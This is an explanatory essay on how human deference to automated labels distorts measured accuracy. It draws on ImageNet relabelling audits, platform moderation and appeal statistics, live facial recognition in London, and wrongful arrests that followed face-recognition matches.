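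The workers who checked ImageNet's labels could only accept or reject what a machine had proposed, like moderators checking flags. They didn't choose from a list of labels or know what the other classes were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) tested how this way of asking affects which labels workers accept. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, collected other plausible labels from ten classifiers, and asked workers about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

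That figure isn't an error rate, because more than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two classes, so more than one label could be right. But workers also accepted several incompatible labels, sometimes as many as ten, for photographs in which they saw only one object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who can't tell them apart may say yes to any breed they are asked about.

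When Tsipras and colleagues showed workers the candidate labels together and asked for the main object, the workers selected far fewer labels. The original question had therefore encouraged agreement, and the search engines may have determined many of the labels. A moderation tool that asks "Is this hate speech?" could also encourage agreement. Asking which rule the post breaks, if any, would be less leading, though the experiment used only photographs of objects.

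### Counting the wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit of such data and covered ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. For each collection, a model estimated how likely each class was for each item, and software flagged items where the model favoured another class over the stored label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a random sample of those flagged in the two largest collections. An item counted as wrongly labelled if fewer than three of the five agreed with the stored label.

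By this method, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of 50 million quick drawings. In ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to test classifiers, the software flagged 5,440 labels and the workers confirmed 2,916 as errors (5.8% of the images). These rates are minimums because nobody checked the unflagged items. The software would not flag a wrong label if the model had learned the same mistake.

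Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained nothing from the 1,000 classes. The annotators could see suggestions from several models, which Volkov and colleagues admit may have influenced them. In an earlier case study on difficult images, annotators adopted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with them. The model may have corrected their mistakes, they may have deferred to it, or both.

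In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues at Google had already relabelled the same images by asking people to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. Guo compared the two sets of new labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) and found that they agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

| Audit of ImageNet's validation images | Method | Original labels judged wrong |
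|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | People checked images that software had flagged | 5.8% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Trained annotators relabelled every image with model suggestions | 11.1% by Guo's count |
| Beyer and colleagues | People accepted or rejected classes proposed by models | 15.7% by Guo's count |

If the two relabellings mark 11.1% and 15.7% of labels as wrong but disagree about 14% of images, they can agree that the label is wrong for only about 6%. A single reported error rate therefore depends on what the auditor chose to count as an error.

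Guo also tested whether classifiers' failures can help find wrong labels. For 1,892 images, none of the 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels gave the official label, and 61% of those labels were wrong according to the newer relabelling. A stored label that no classifier gives is therefore worth rechecking. But rechecking only these labels would find about a fifth of all the wrong ones, because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label for each of the others.

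### Labelling short videos at TikTok

ImageNet's errors mostly distort research, but wrong labels on a platform can affect the people who post there. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that labels about 200,000 videos a day. TikTok uses the labels to estimate how common violations are and to train smaller models, not to remove videos directly. The smaller models help decide whether a video should lose visibility or be removed.

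For a fairly clear category such as clickbait, the system accepts the model's label if the estimated probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A person labels the videos in between, and if the person and the model disagree, a second person decides. In more subjective categories, such as sexually suggestive content, two people used to label each video and a third settled disagreements. The model now replaces one of the first two. Chen and colleagues chose not to use several models because the models tended to give the same answer, so a majority vote among them would add little. For the same reason, people should judge the videos without seeing the model's answer.

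Quality-control staff recheck random samples of automatically accepted and human labels at the same rate. This can catch errors that no user appeals, but sampling at an equal rate gives little information about smaller groups. For example, if staff recheck 1% of the 200,000 daily labels and a language accounts for 2% of the videos, they would see only 40 videos in that language a day, too few to notice quickly that the model makes more mistakes in it.

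Chen and colleagues tested whether errors differed by language. In the language group where their most advanced model performed worst, it wrongly labelled 13.2% of harmless videos as sexually suggestive. They compare this with a rate of 8.6% but don't say which group that describes. It matches the rate for all languages combined, as calculated from the model's overall results. They warn that such a model could mistake regional dress or slang for a violation. But the test set contained only 778 harmless videos across all languages. If 150 of them were in the weakest group, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

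If the difference is real, the smaller models could learn to flag videos similar to the wrongly labelled ones, and TikTok's estimates could overstate how common violations are in that language. Chen and colleagues say the system needs a broader audit before it accepts a larger share of labels automatically.

### How deference raises measured accuracy

To measure a model's accuracy, a company compares its labels with reference labels, which often come from human reviewers. If the reviewers have deferred to the model, the comparison partly measures the model against itself. Suppose a model labels ten posts:

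| Posts | Correct label | Model's label | Reviewer who judges alone | Reviewer who sees the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| 4–7 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 8–9 | Harmless | Violation | Harmless | Violation |
| 10 | Violation | Harmless | Violation | Violation |

The model is right about seven of the ten posts, so its accuracy is 70% when measured against the reviewer who judges alone. The other reviewer corrects the model on post 10 but defers to it on posts 8 and 9, so its measured accuracy is 90%, although the model hasn't changed. Its measured precision rises from 60% to 100% because this reviewer has confirmed all five of its flags.

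If reviewers are right whenever they don't defer, then:

measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) × d

Here a is the model's true accuracy and d is the share of its errors on which reviewers defer. In the example, d is two thirds. If d were 30%, as in the earlier face-matching estimate, a model that was 70% accurate would appear to be 79% accurate.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose the company trains a new model on the second reviewer's labels, and the model reproduces all ten. The new model is right about eight posts, but its accuracy measured against those labels is 100%. Further comparison with the stored labels won't reveal that posts 8 and 9 are harmless, so the company would need new labels from people who hadn't seen the model's answers.

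In a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators, GPT-4 scored higher when it was tested against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions and others worked without them. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions and 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone.

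These themes have no agreed right answers, so some suggestions may have improved the labels. The annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but most reported more confidence in their work. A majority vote of five people didn't remove the model's influence.

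## Records from platforms, police forces and schools

Unlike researchers who plant wrong labels in an experiment, a platform or police force usually doesn't know which labels are wrong, so it counts other things, such as removals, appeals, alerts and arrests. These figures come from real work, but each depends on what the organisation counted, what it divided by, and how cases entered the count.

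### Who removes posts on Facebook

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation and to file a record of each decision in a public database. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found gaps in this database, including limited reporting by platforms and too little information about the posts. Outsiders therefore can't use the database to check whether a label was right.

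Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) records 23.8 million removals of posts other than advertisements in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software made 81% of them, but the share varied widely from rule to rule.

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
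| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |

Without spam, software's overall share falls to 66%. A reviewer's deference can't cause a wrong removal by software, though a reviewer may later defer to the software on appeal. Deference could therefore explain many of the initial mistakes on bullying but few of those on nudity.

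Meta's staff review every notice of illegal content submitted under the Act, although they apply the first decision to duplicates. How often they agree with a notice clearly depends on who sent it. They removed or restricted content after 19% of about 654,000 notices from ordinary users, and after 79% of the 401 notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations approved by national regulators.

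A similar figure for software flags would help researchers study deference. A count of removals can't supply it, because flags that reviewers reject don't lead to removals. Fewer people now do this reviewing at Meta, whose moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, according to Social Media Today.

### Platforms' estimates of their own mistakes

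Meta estimates its precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has removed. *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Instagram's figure was just above 87% in the third quarter of 2025.

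For that earlier quarter, Meta also divided its mistakes by all the posts on both platforms and got less than one in 1,000. This rate counts the same mistakes as the rate of one removal in ten, but it is much lower because Meta removed less than 1% of all posts. It would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

A platform-wide average can also hide a serious failure. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but Meta described its mistake rate for the quarter as otherwise consistent.

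The estimates also depend on the people who label the samples. If they know that Meta removed every post in the sample, they may lean towards confirming the removals, as annotators did when they saw a model's suggestions. Meta attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to new training and review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It is now starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes in both tasks.

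TikTok's figures are higher. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. Social Media Today reports that TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half had been "confirmed as correct". If both figures measure the same thing, the share of mistakes tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, but TikTok may have changed the definition. If TikTok counts a decision as correct unless a user appeals successfully, the 97.6% also includes any mistakes that nobody appealed.

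In July 2026, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts responded to complaints about wrongful bans by claiming that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts in question, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

The claim that the tools make 13% fewer mistakes than staff may well be true, but it is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If staff make 100 mistakes in a given number of decisions, the tools would make 87. If Meta then used the tools to make 15% more decisions, the total would return to about 100. The 13% could also combine a large improvement on spam with more mistakes about accounts, which matter more to the people affected. The claim also compares the tools only with staff, but a user facing a ban would want to know whether the tools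 do better alone or with a person checking them.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Appeals produce much higher figures. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. This percentage can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

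Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If 20% of the wrongly treated users appeal, and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones. Reviewers who judge every appeal correctly will overturn 34% of them, about seven times the true error rate. In general:

overturn rate = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Here w is the share of decisions that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b is the share of rightly treated users who appeal. Many combinations of these values give the same overturn rate. If 10% of the removals were wrong but only one in ten of the wrongly treated users appealed, there would again be 10,000 justified appeals. With the same 19,000 unjustified appeals, the platform would have made twice as many mistakes, but the overturn rate would still be 34%.

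The formula also depends on appeal reviewers always being right. If they defer to the original decision in 30% of the justified appeals, they overturn only 7,000 of the 29,000, or 24%. A falling overturn rate can therefore mean that the platform makes fewer mistakes, that users have given up appealing, or that reviewers defer more often.

Overturned decisions are more useful as a minimum count of errors. If the reviewers in the first example overturn 10,000 of the million removals and are right each time, at least 1% of the removals were wrong. This count leaves out the other 40,000 mistakes, which the reviewers never see.

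### Appeals to an outside body

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its staff look at the post and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), they did this in 2,907 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

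| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of these cases concern posts that somebody wanted removed, so the 59% mainly reflects missed violations. Campaign groups chose many of the posts. Three groups that work against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre sided with them in 68%. A group that knows the rules and picks its cases carefully should win often, even if the platform is accurate overall.

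The cases about removals are more relevant to false labels. The Centre overturned 111 of the 229 nudity removals it reviewed across platforms. Software makes nearly all of Facebook's nudity removals in the EU. The Centre also overturned 65 of 100 removals involving drugs, weapons and other restricted goods. Both figures show that platforms remove many harmless posts, but they cover only removals that users cared enough to dispute, so they don't give the error rate for either rule.

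In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the post, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these as overturned would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88% without any new evidence that the platforms had been wrong.

Most of the default decisions concern suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and could review fewer than 3% of them. If platforms tend to supply the post when the violation is obvious, the 35% overturn rate underestimates the rate for all the disputes. The Centre doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it can't help some of the people with the most to lose from a false label.

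A successful dispute may also have no effect, because the Centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. The Centre had made more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three campaign groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### How fast labels appear on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a log of the labels its moderation service applies, so researchers can study its decisions without relying on the company's own statistics. Singh and colleagues collected the labels from 2025 and recovered the posts behind 10.7 million of them. They couldn't recover about a third of the labelled posts, partly because users had deleted them.

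The log doesn't record whether software or a person applied a label, so Singh and colleagues inferred this from the delay between a post and its label. Half of the "porn" labels appeared within about six seconds, too soon for a person to have reviewed the posts. The median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", which suggests that people were involved.

A short delay is strong evidence of automation, but a long one is weaker evidence of human review, since software could also act late, for example after a user's report. Bluesky's transparency report mostly supports the inference, confirming that people apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The label for sexual themes in art took a median of nearly 11 days, but Bluesky reported that nobody applied it by hand in 2025. According to an earlier Bluesky report, moderators mostly used this label when artists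 appealed after software had mistaken their drawings for something else.

To measure precision, Singh and colleagues took 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 from each of nine categories. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was harmful, and a third broke ties. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the posts. Agreement was 90.3% for the mostly automated labels and 75.5% for those applied mostly by people.

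The 83.7% figure gives every category equal weight, although Bluesky applied about 7.4 million "porn" labels and only 12,000 for threats. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises the figure to about 95%, because the researchers agreed with all 111 of the "porn" labels they checked. The 95% figure is a better estimate of how often a randomly chosen label is right, but the 83.7% is more useful for judging the service's performance across different kinds of harm.

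Bluesky's moderators aren't necessarily less accurate than its software, since they mostly handle harder categories. The researchers disagreed with the moderators most often about rudeness, accepting only 51% of those labels. Nearly all of those posts were replies, and the researchers read them without the rest of the conversation, so a moderator who had seen the whole exchange may have been right.

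Singh and colleagues also checked 1,000 random posts and found 27 they considered harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled six. This suggests that Bluesky labels about 22% of harmful posts, but with only 27 examples the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 42%. All six carried automated labels. Human moderators had labelled none of the 17 posts in the categories that need human judgement, probably because they mainly see reported posts.

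Some of the misses come from thresholds. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier and applies fixed rules to its scores, such as a minimum of 0.96 for self-harm. Singh and colleagues looked for unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful images that the system had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave high scores only in categories that the rules did not cover.

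The study can show where a person was probably involved, but not whether that person deferred to the machine's label. The log contains the labels that Bluesky applied, but not the flags that moderators rejected.

### Arrests without independent evidence

In January 2025 the Washington Post published a review of 23 US police departments that had detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people whom the software had identified, without independent evidence connecting those people to the crime.

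These figures count departments, so the share of arrests after a face match that lacked other evidence may not be 65%. A department with one such arrest counts the same as a department with fifty. The review also covered only departments with detailed records. Departments that record less may be more careless or may seldom use the technology, so the proportion may differ in the rest of the country. Some of the people arrested may have been guilty, since a match can be correct without corroboration.

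Still, the review is more direct evidence of deference than anything the platforms publish. Rules like those in New York treat a match as a lead that an investigator must corroborate. An officer who makes an arrest on a match alone has relied on the software for evidence that the investigation was supposed to provide. The records can't show why officers did this. They may have trusted the software, or been short of time and expected the courts to catch any mistakes.

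### Street cameras in London

Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it flags. The sociologist Pete Fussey and the human-rights lawyer Daragh Murray observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early deployments and published their findings in July 2019. They were able to assess 42 alerts.

Officers judged 26 of these alerts credible and rejected the other 16. They stopped 22 of the 26 people and lost the other four in the crowd. Identity checks showed that the match was correct for eight of those stopped and wrong for 14. Officers confirmed 19% of all 42 alerts, or 36% of those that led to a stop.

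Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes a "presumption to intervene" that Fussey and Murray observed, in which officers tended to act on the system's matches even when the matches were wrong. The article treats this as a form of automation bias. But officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, so they were using some judgment. A stop is also a way of checking an alert, and an officer might reasonably speak to somebody while doubting the match, though the check still burdens the person stopped.

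The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, during which the cameras scanned more than three million faces. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force put its false-alert rate at 0.0003%. That corresponds to ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. A later police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts "last year", probably because it covers a different period.

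The 0.0003% is a rate per face scanned, while the 19% from the trials is the share of alerts that were confirmed as matches. Few people who walk past a camera are on the watchlist or trigger an alert, so a rate per face will be tiny for almost any usable system. Someone the system has flagged needs to know how often its alerts are wrong.

Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations and received one alert, which was false. The false-alert rate was at most 0.0002% per face, slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's, yet the share of alerts that were false was 100%. One alert is too few to judge the system by, but the trial illustrates the effect of a low base rate, because hardly anyone on the watchlist seems to have passed the cameras.

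The share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that are false has also fallen sharply since the trials. If each of the 962 arrests followed a separate correct alert, no more than about 1% of its alerts were false. Better software, a stricter threshold or a different watchlist could each help explain the improvement. But a correct alert means only that the person is on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, points out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

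Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In the early trials, if all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers acted on 14 of the 30 false alerts whose outcome is known, or 47%. Six out of ten is no better, though the numbers are too small to show a change in either direction. The fall in mistaken stops therefore seems to come from the system raising fewer false alerts, and there is no sign that officers have become better at rejecting them.

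The counts also don't measure how many of the mistakes came from deference, because the officers might have made some of them if they had compared the two faces without an alert. Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that forces should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers decide differently from the tool. Better training records would also help. An audit by the UK's data-protection regulator found that the Metropolitan Police doesn't refresh its training on live facial recognition or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

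Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times. If a fifth were, it would do so less than once in 10,000. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because people are more likely to resemble others of the same ethnicity. Ten alerts are too few to establish how large the difference is, but they don't show that the system treats everyone alike.

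### School alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Some American schools use Gaggle, a program that scans what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or nudity. The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School staff judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

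Staff in Lawrence were willing to reject the machine's label, as the research on rare targets would predict. They may also have dismissed some real threats, but the records can't show whether they did, because a wrongly dismissed alert would count as "no issue" unless something happened later.

The share of dismissed alerts also isn't exactly Gaggle's error rate. An essay about suicide may contain the words the software looks for but give no cause for concern. Staff may also have followed up some alerts as a precaution, so the third that weren't dismissed didn't necessarily involve real danger. Nobody counted the students in trouble whom the software never flagged.

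Rejecting a flag doesn't always prevent harm, because the software or the school may already have acted on it. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photography students' pictures as nudity and removed them from the students' accounts. The school called the students to the office. Some had copies on their own devices and could show that the pictures were harmless. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alerts.

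## Case reports of arrests after false face matches

The Washington Post's review counted police departments that had arrested people on a face match without independent evidence, but it couldn't show why officers had relied on the match. Lawsuits over wrongful arrests give more detail about individual decisions, but they are one side's account. No court has yet established the facts in the cases of Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, the two best-documented cases described here.

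### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under twelve if she wanted to leave with him. She refused, he asked again, and she called her mother. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes what he alleges the police did next.

An officer watched the restaurant's security footage the following morning and photographed the computer screen with his phone. In the photographs, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant manager told the investigator that the man was a regular customer. The investigator searched local booking photographs and the county's sex-offender register without success, then sent pictures to other police forces. Dillon's lawyers believe the investigator sent the phone photographs, although he had the footage itself.

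On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run the pictures through a face-recognition program. The investigator recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman living more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon's lawyers believe that the sergeant didn't mention how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored, and the investigator apparently never asked.

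The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and has a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon says the investigator answered that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was "convinced". If so, the investigator did compare the faces. People in the face-matching experiments accepted a weaker resemblance as a match after seeing a "same" label, and the 93% match may have had the same effect on him.

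In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The manager had been busy during the incident and hadn't followed the whole exchange. The police never showed the girl any photographs. Two days later, an analyst searched number-plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles and found no record of either in the county between 1 and 3 November.

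The plate search was only weak evidence that Dillon was not there, since he could have come in another car or by a road without a reader. If, for example, the readers would have recorded a visitor's car 60% of the time, finding nothing should have cut the odds that he was there by more than half. The distance was a better reason for doubt, since a regular customer is unlikely to live 300 miles away.

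The investigator applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, after six months with no entries in the case file. Dillon alleges that the application mentioned the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out the plate search, the "regular customer", the distance, the poor pictures and his denial. A judge signed the warrant the next day. If the allegation is true, the judge saw only the evidence that supported the match and had little chance of catching the error.

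A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest, once his lawyer had provided evidence that he had been at work on the day in question, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

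### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating a similar fraud, ran the face on one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI, which has more than 60 billion images from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The search returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

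West Fargo police say they passed on this lead at Fargo's request. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, says his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the security pictures of the woman in the bank, so they believed the software had connected Lipps with that woman. Finding the person pictured on a fake ID doesn't identify the person who used it, because a fraudster can put anyone's photograph on one.

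Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective compared the bank video by eye with Lipps's social media and driving-licence photograph, and wrote that the face, build and hair were similar. Lipps alleges that her face, build and tattoos were clearly different. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. FindLaw notes that the local prosecutor's office applied for the warrant and a judge agreed that there was probable cause.

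West Fargo police had the same lead but charged nobody, saying they lacked the evidence. Their case was separate, and Fargo police may have had evidence that they didn't. Still, their decision suggests that a detective could look at this match and decide not to charge anyone.

Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where her lawyer produced bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The prosecutors, the detective and a judge then agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026), she had been unable to pay $100,000 in bail.

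The match was not the only reason she spent nearly six months in jail. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* cites court records indicating that part of her time in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations. Contesting her extradition also took time. But Fargo police could have looked into her whereabouts much sooner. Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* describes an email that notified six Fargo detectives of her arrest in July, nearly five months before the department says it knew.

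Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the defendants deny that they broke the law or relied on the match alone, but acknowledge that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training. They have asked the court to dismiss the case permanently.

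After the case became public, the Fargo Police Department stopped its officers from using other departments' face-recognition systems. In its new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), the department asks officers to submit every available picture of a suspect, which would have avoided the misunderstanding with West Fargo. One reason it gives is a "broader pool of potential suspects", which will also contain more innocent people.

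### A correct match with an innocent person

It isn't clear whether Clearview misidentified Lipps. If the fraudster had put Lipps's own photograph on the fake ID, the software matched the face correctly, but the police misinterpreted the match. If the photograph showed somebody else, the match itself was also wrong.

In another Jacksonville case, the software correctly identified the man in the photographs, but he was innocent. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from a supermarket manager's Facebook page. A face search identified the manager, and the sheriff's office arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby. A more accurate system would have been even more likely to identify him,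 so only an investigation into who had sent the pictures could have protected him.

### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a match

Police often treat a witness's choice from a photo line-up as a second, independent identification. The application for Dillon's warrant pointed out that the manager had picked the same man as the software.

In an ordinary line-up, the suspect appears among fillers, people the police know to be innocent and have chosen because they look like the suspect. This protects an innocent man whom the police suspect because of, for example, a mistaken tip. He has no particular resemblance to the culprit, so a witness who guesses has no special reason to pick him. A face search removes that protection because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. The fillers are chosen to match the suspect, not the culprit, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does.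 A witness looking for the closest face will tend to choose the suspect even if he is innocent.

A line-up adds little evidence when witnesses pick innocent look-alikes nearly as often as guilty suspects. In a hypothetical case, a witness would pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time, an innocent suspect from a mistaken tip 10% of the time, and an innocent suspect whom software found as a look-alike 50% of the time. If the suspect had a 10% chance of being guilty before the line-up, the witness's choice raises that chance to about 44% if he came from a tip, but only 13% if software found him.

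The manager's confidence made her choice look stronger than it was. She said she knew the culprit as a regular customer, which should have made her a better witness than most, but she chose a man who says he had never been to the town. Police could make the lineup fairer by taking the fillers from the same candidate list, since they would all resemble the culprit. Evidence that doesn't depend on faces, such as phone location or payment records, would be better still.

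According to Dillon's lawyers, more than half of the known US wrongful arrests after face searches involved a false identification from a line-up. In one such case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft of watches from a shop more than a year earlier. According to his *First Amended Complaint* (2024), the footage was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat that hid his face and never looked directly into the camera. Williams spent 30 hours in jail. His case made national news that June, yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match and another line-up. Detroit later settled Williams's lawsuit and now forbids arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

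An officer who looks at the match has the same difficulty as a witness. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer's in Maryland, an officer confirmed the false match by eye. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles away from the crime and had an alibi the police could have checked.

### Trusting a match over a driving licence

At the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, face-recognition software matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a driving licence in his own name that met the federal Real ID standard. The officer who arrested him suggested that an employee of the state's motor-vehicle department might have helped him get a false one, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

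The city prosecutor's office couldn't confirm that Killinger was the banned man and asked a detective to investigate. She watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. She found no evidence of a conspiracy. Court records indicate that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

The officer had to weigh the face match against Killinger's licence, and either could have been wrong. The casino's security director testified that the system's false-positive rate was around 10%, while a former guard swore that up to half of the alerts he saw were false. If the director meant that 10% of alerts were false, the odds that an alert was right were 9 to 1 before anyone saw a licence. If one in 100 banned people would carry a convincing licence in another name, Killinger's licence would cut those odds to 9 to 100, or about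 an 8% chance that he was the banned man. If half of alerts were false, the chance would be about 1%. On the same assumption about licences, the officer would have been right to believe the match over the licence only if fewer than about one alert in 100 was false.

By their own figures, police in London have avoided this mistake more often, since none of the ten false alerts they reported in a year led to an arrest. Officers there stop the person near the camera and can check their identity immediately. Dillon and Lipps had no chance to show who they were before their arrests, because the police had already obtained a warrant. Killinger had that chance, but the officer found a reason to discount his licence.

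### Software or investigators

Police leaders tend to blame poor investigation. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of an officer who offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs a face database that police across Florida use. It said that its results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on one. Fargo's interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the department's first investigation "could have been more complete".

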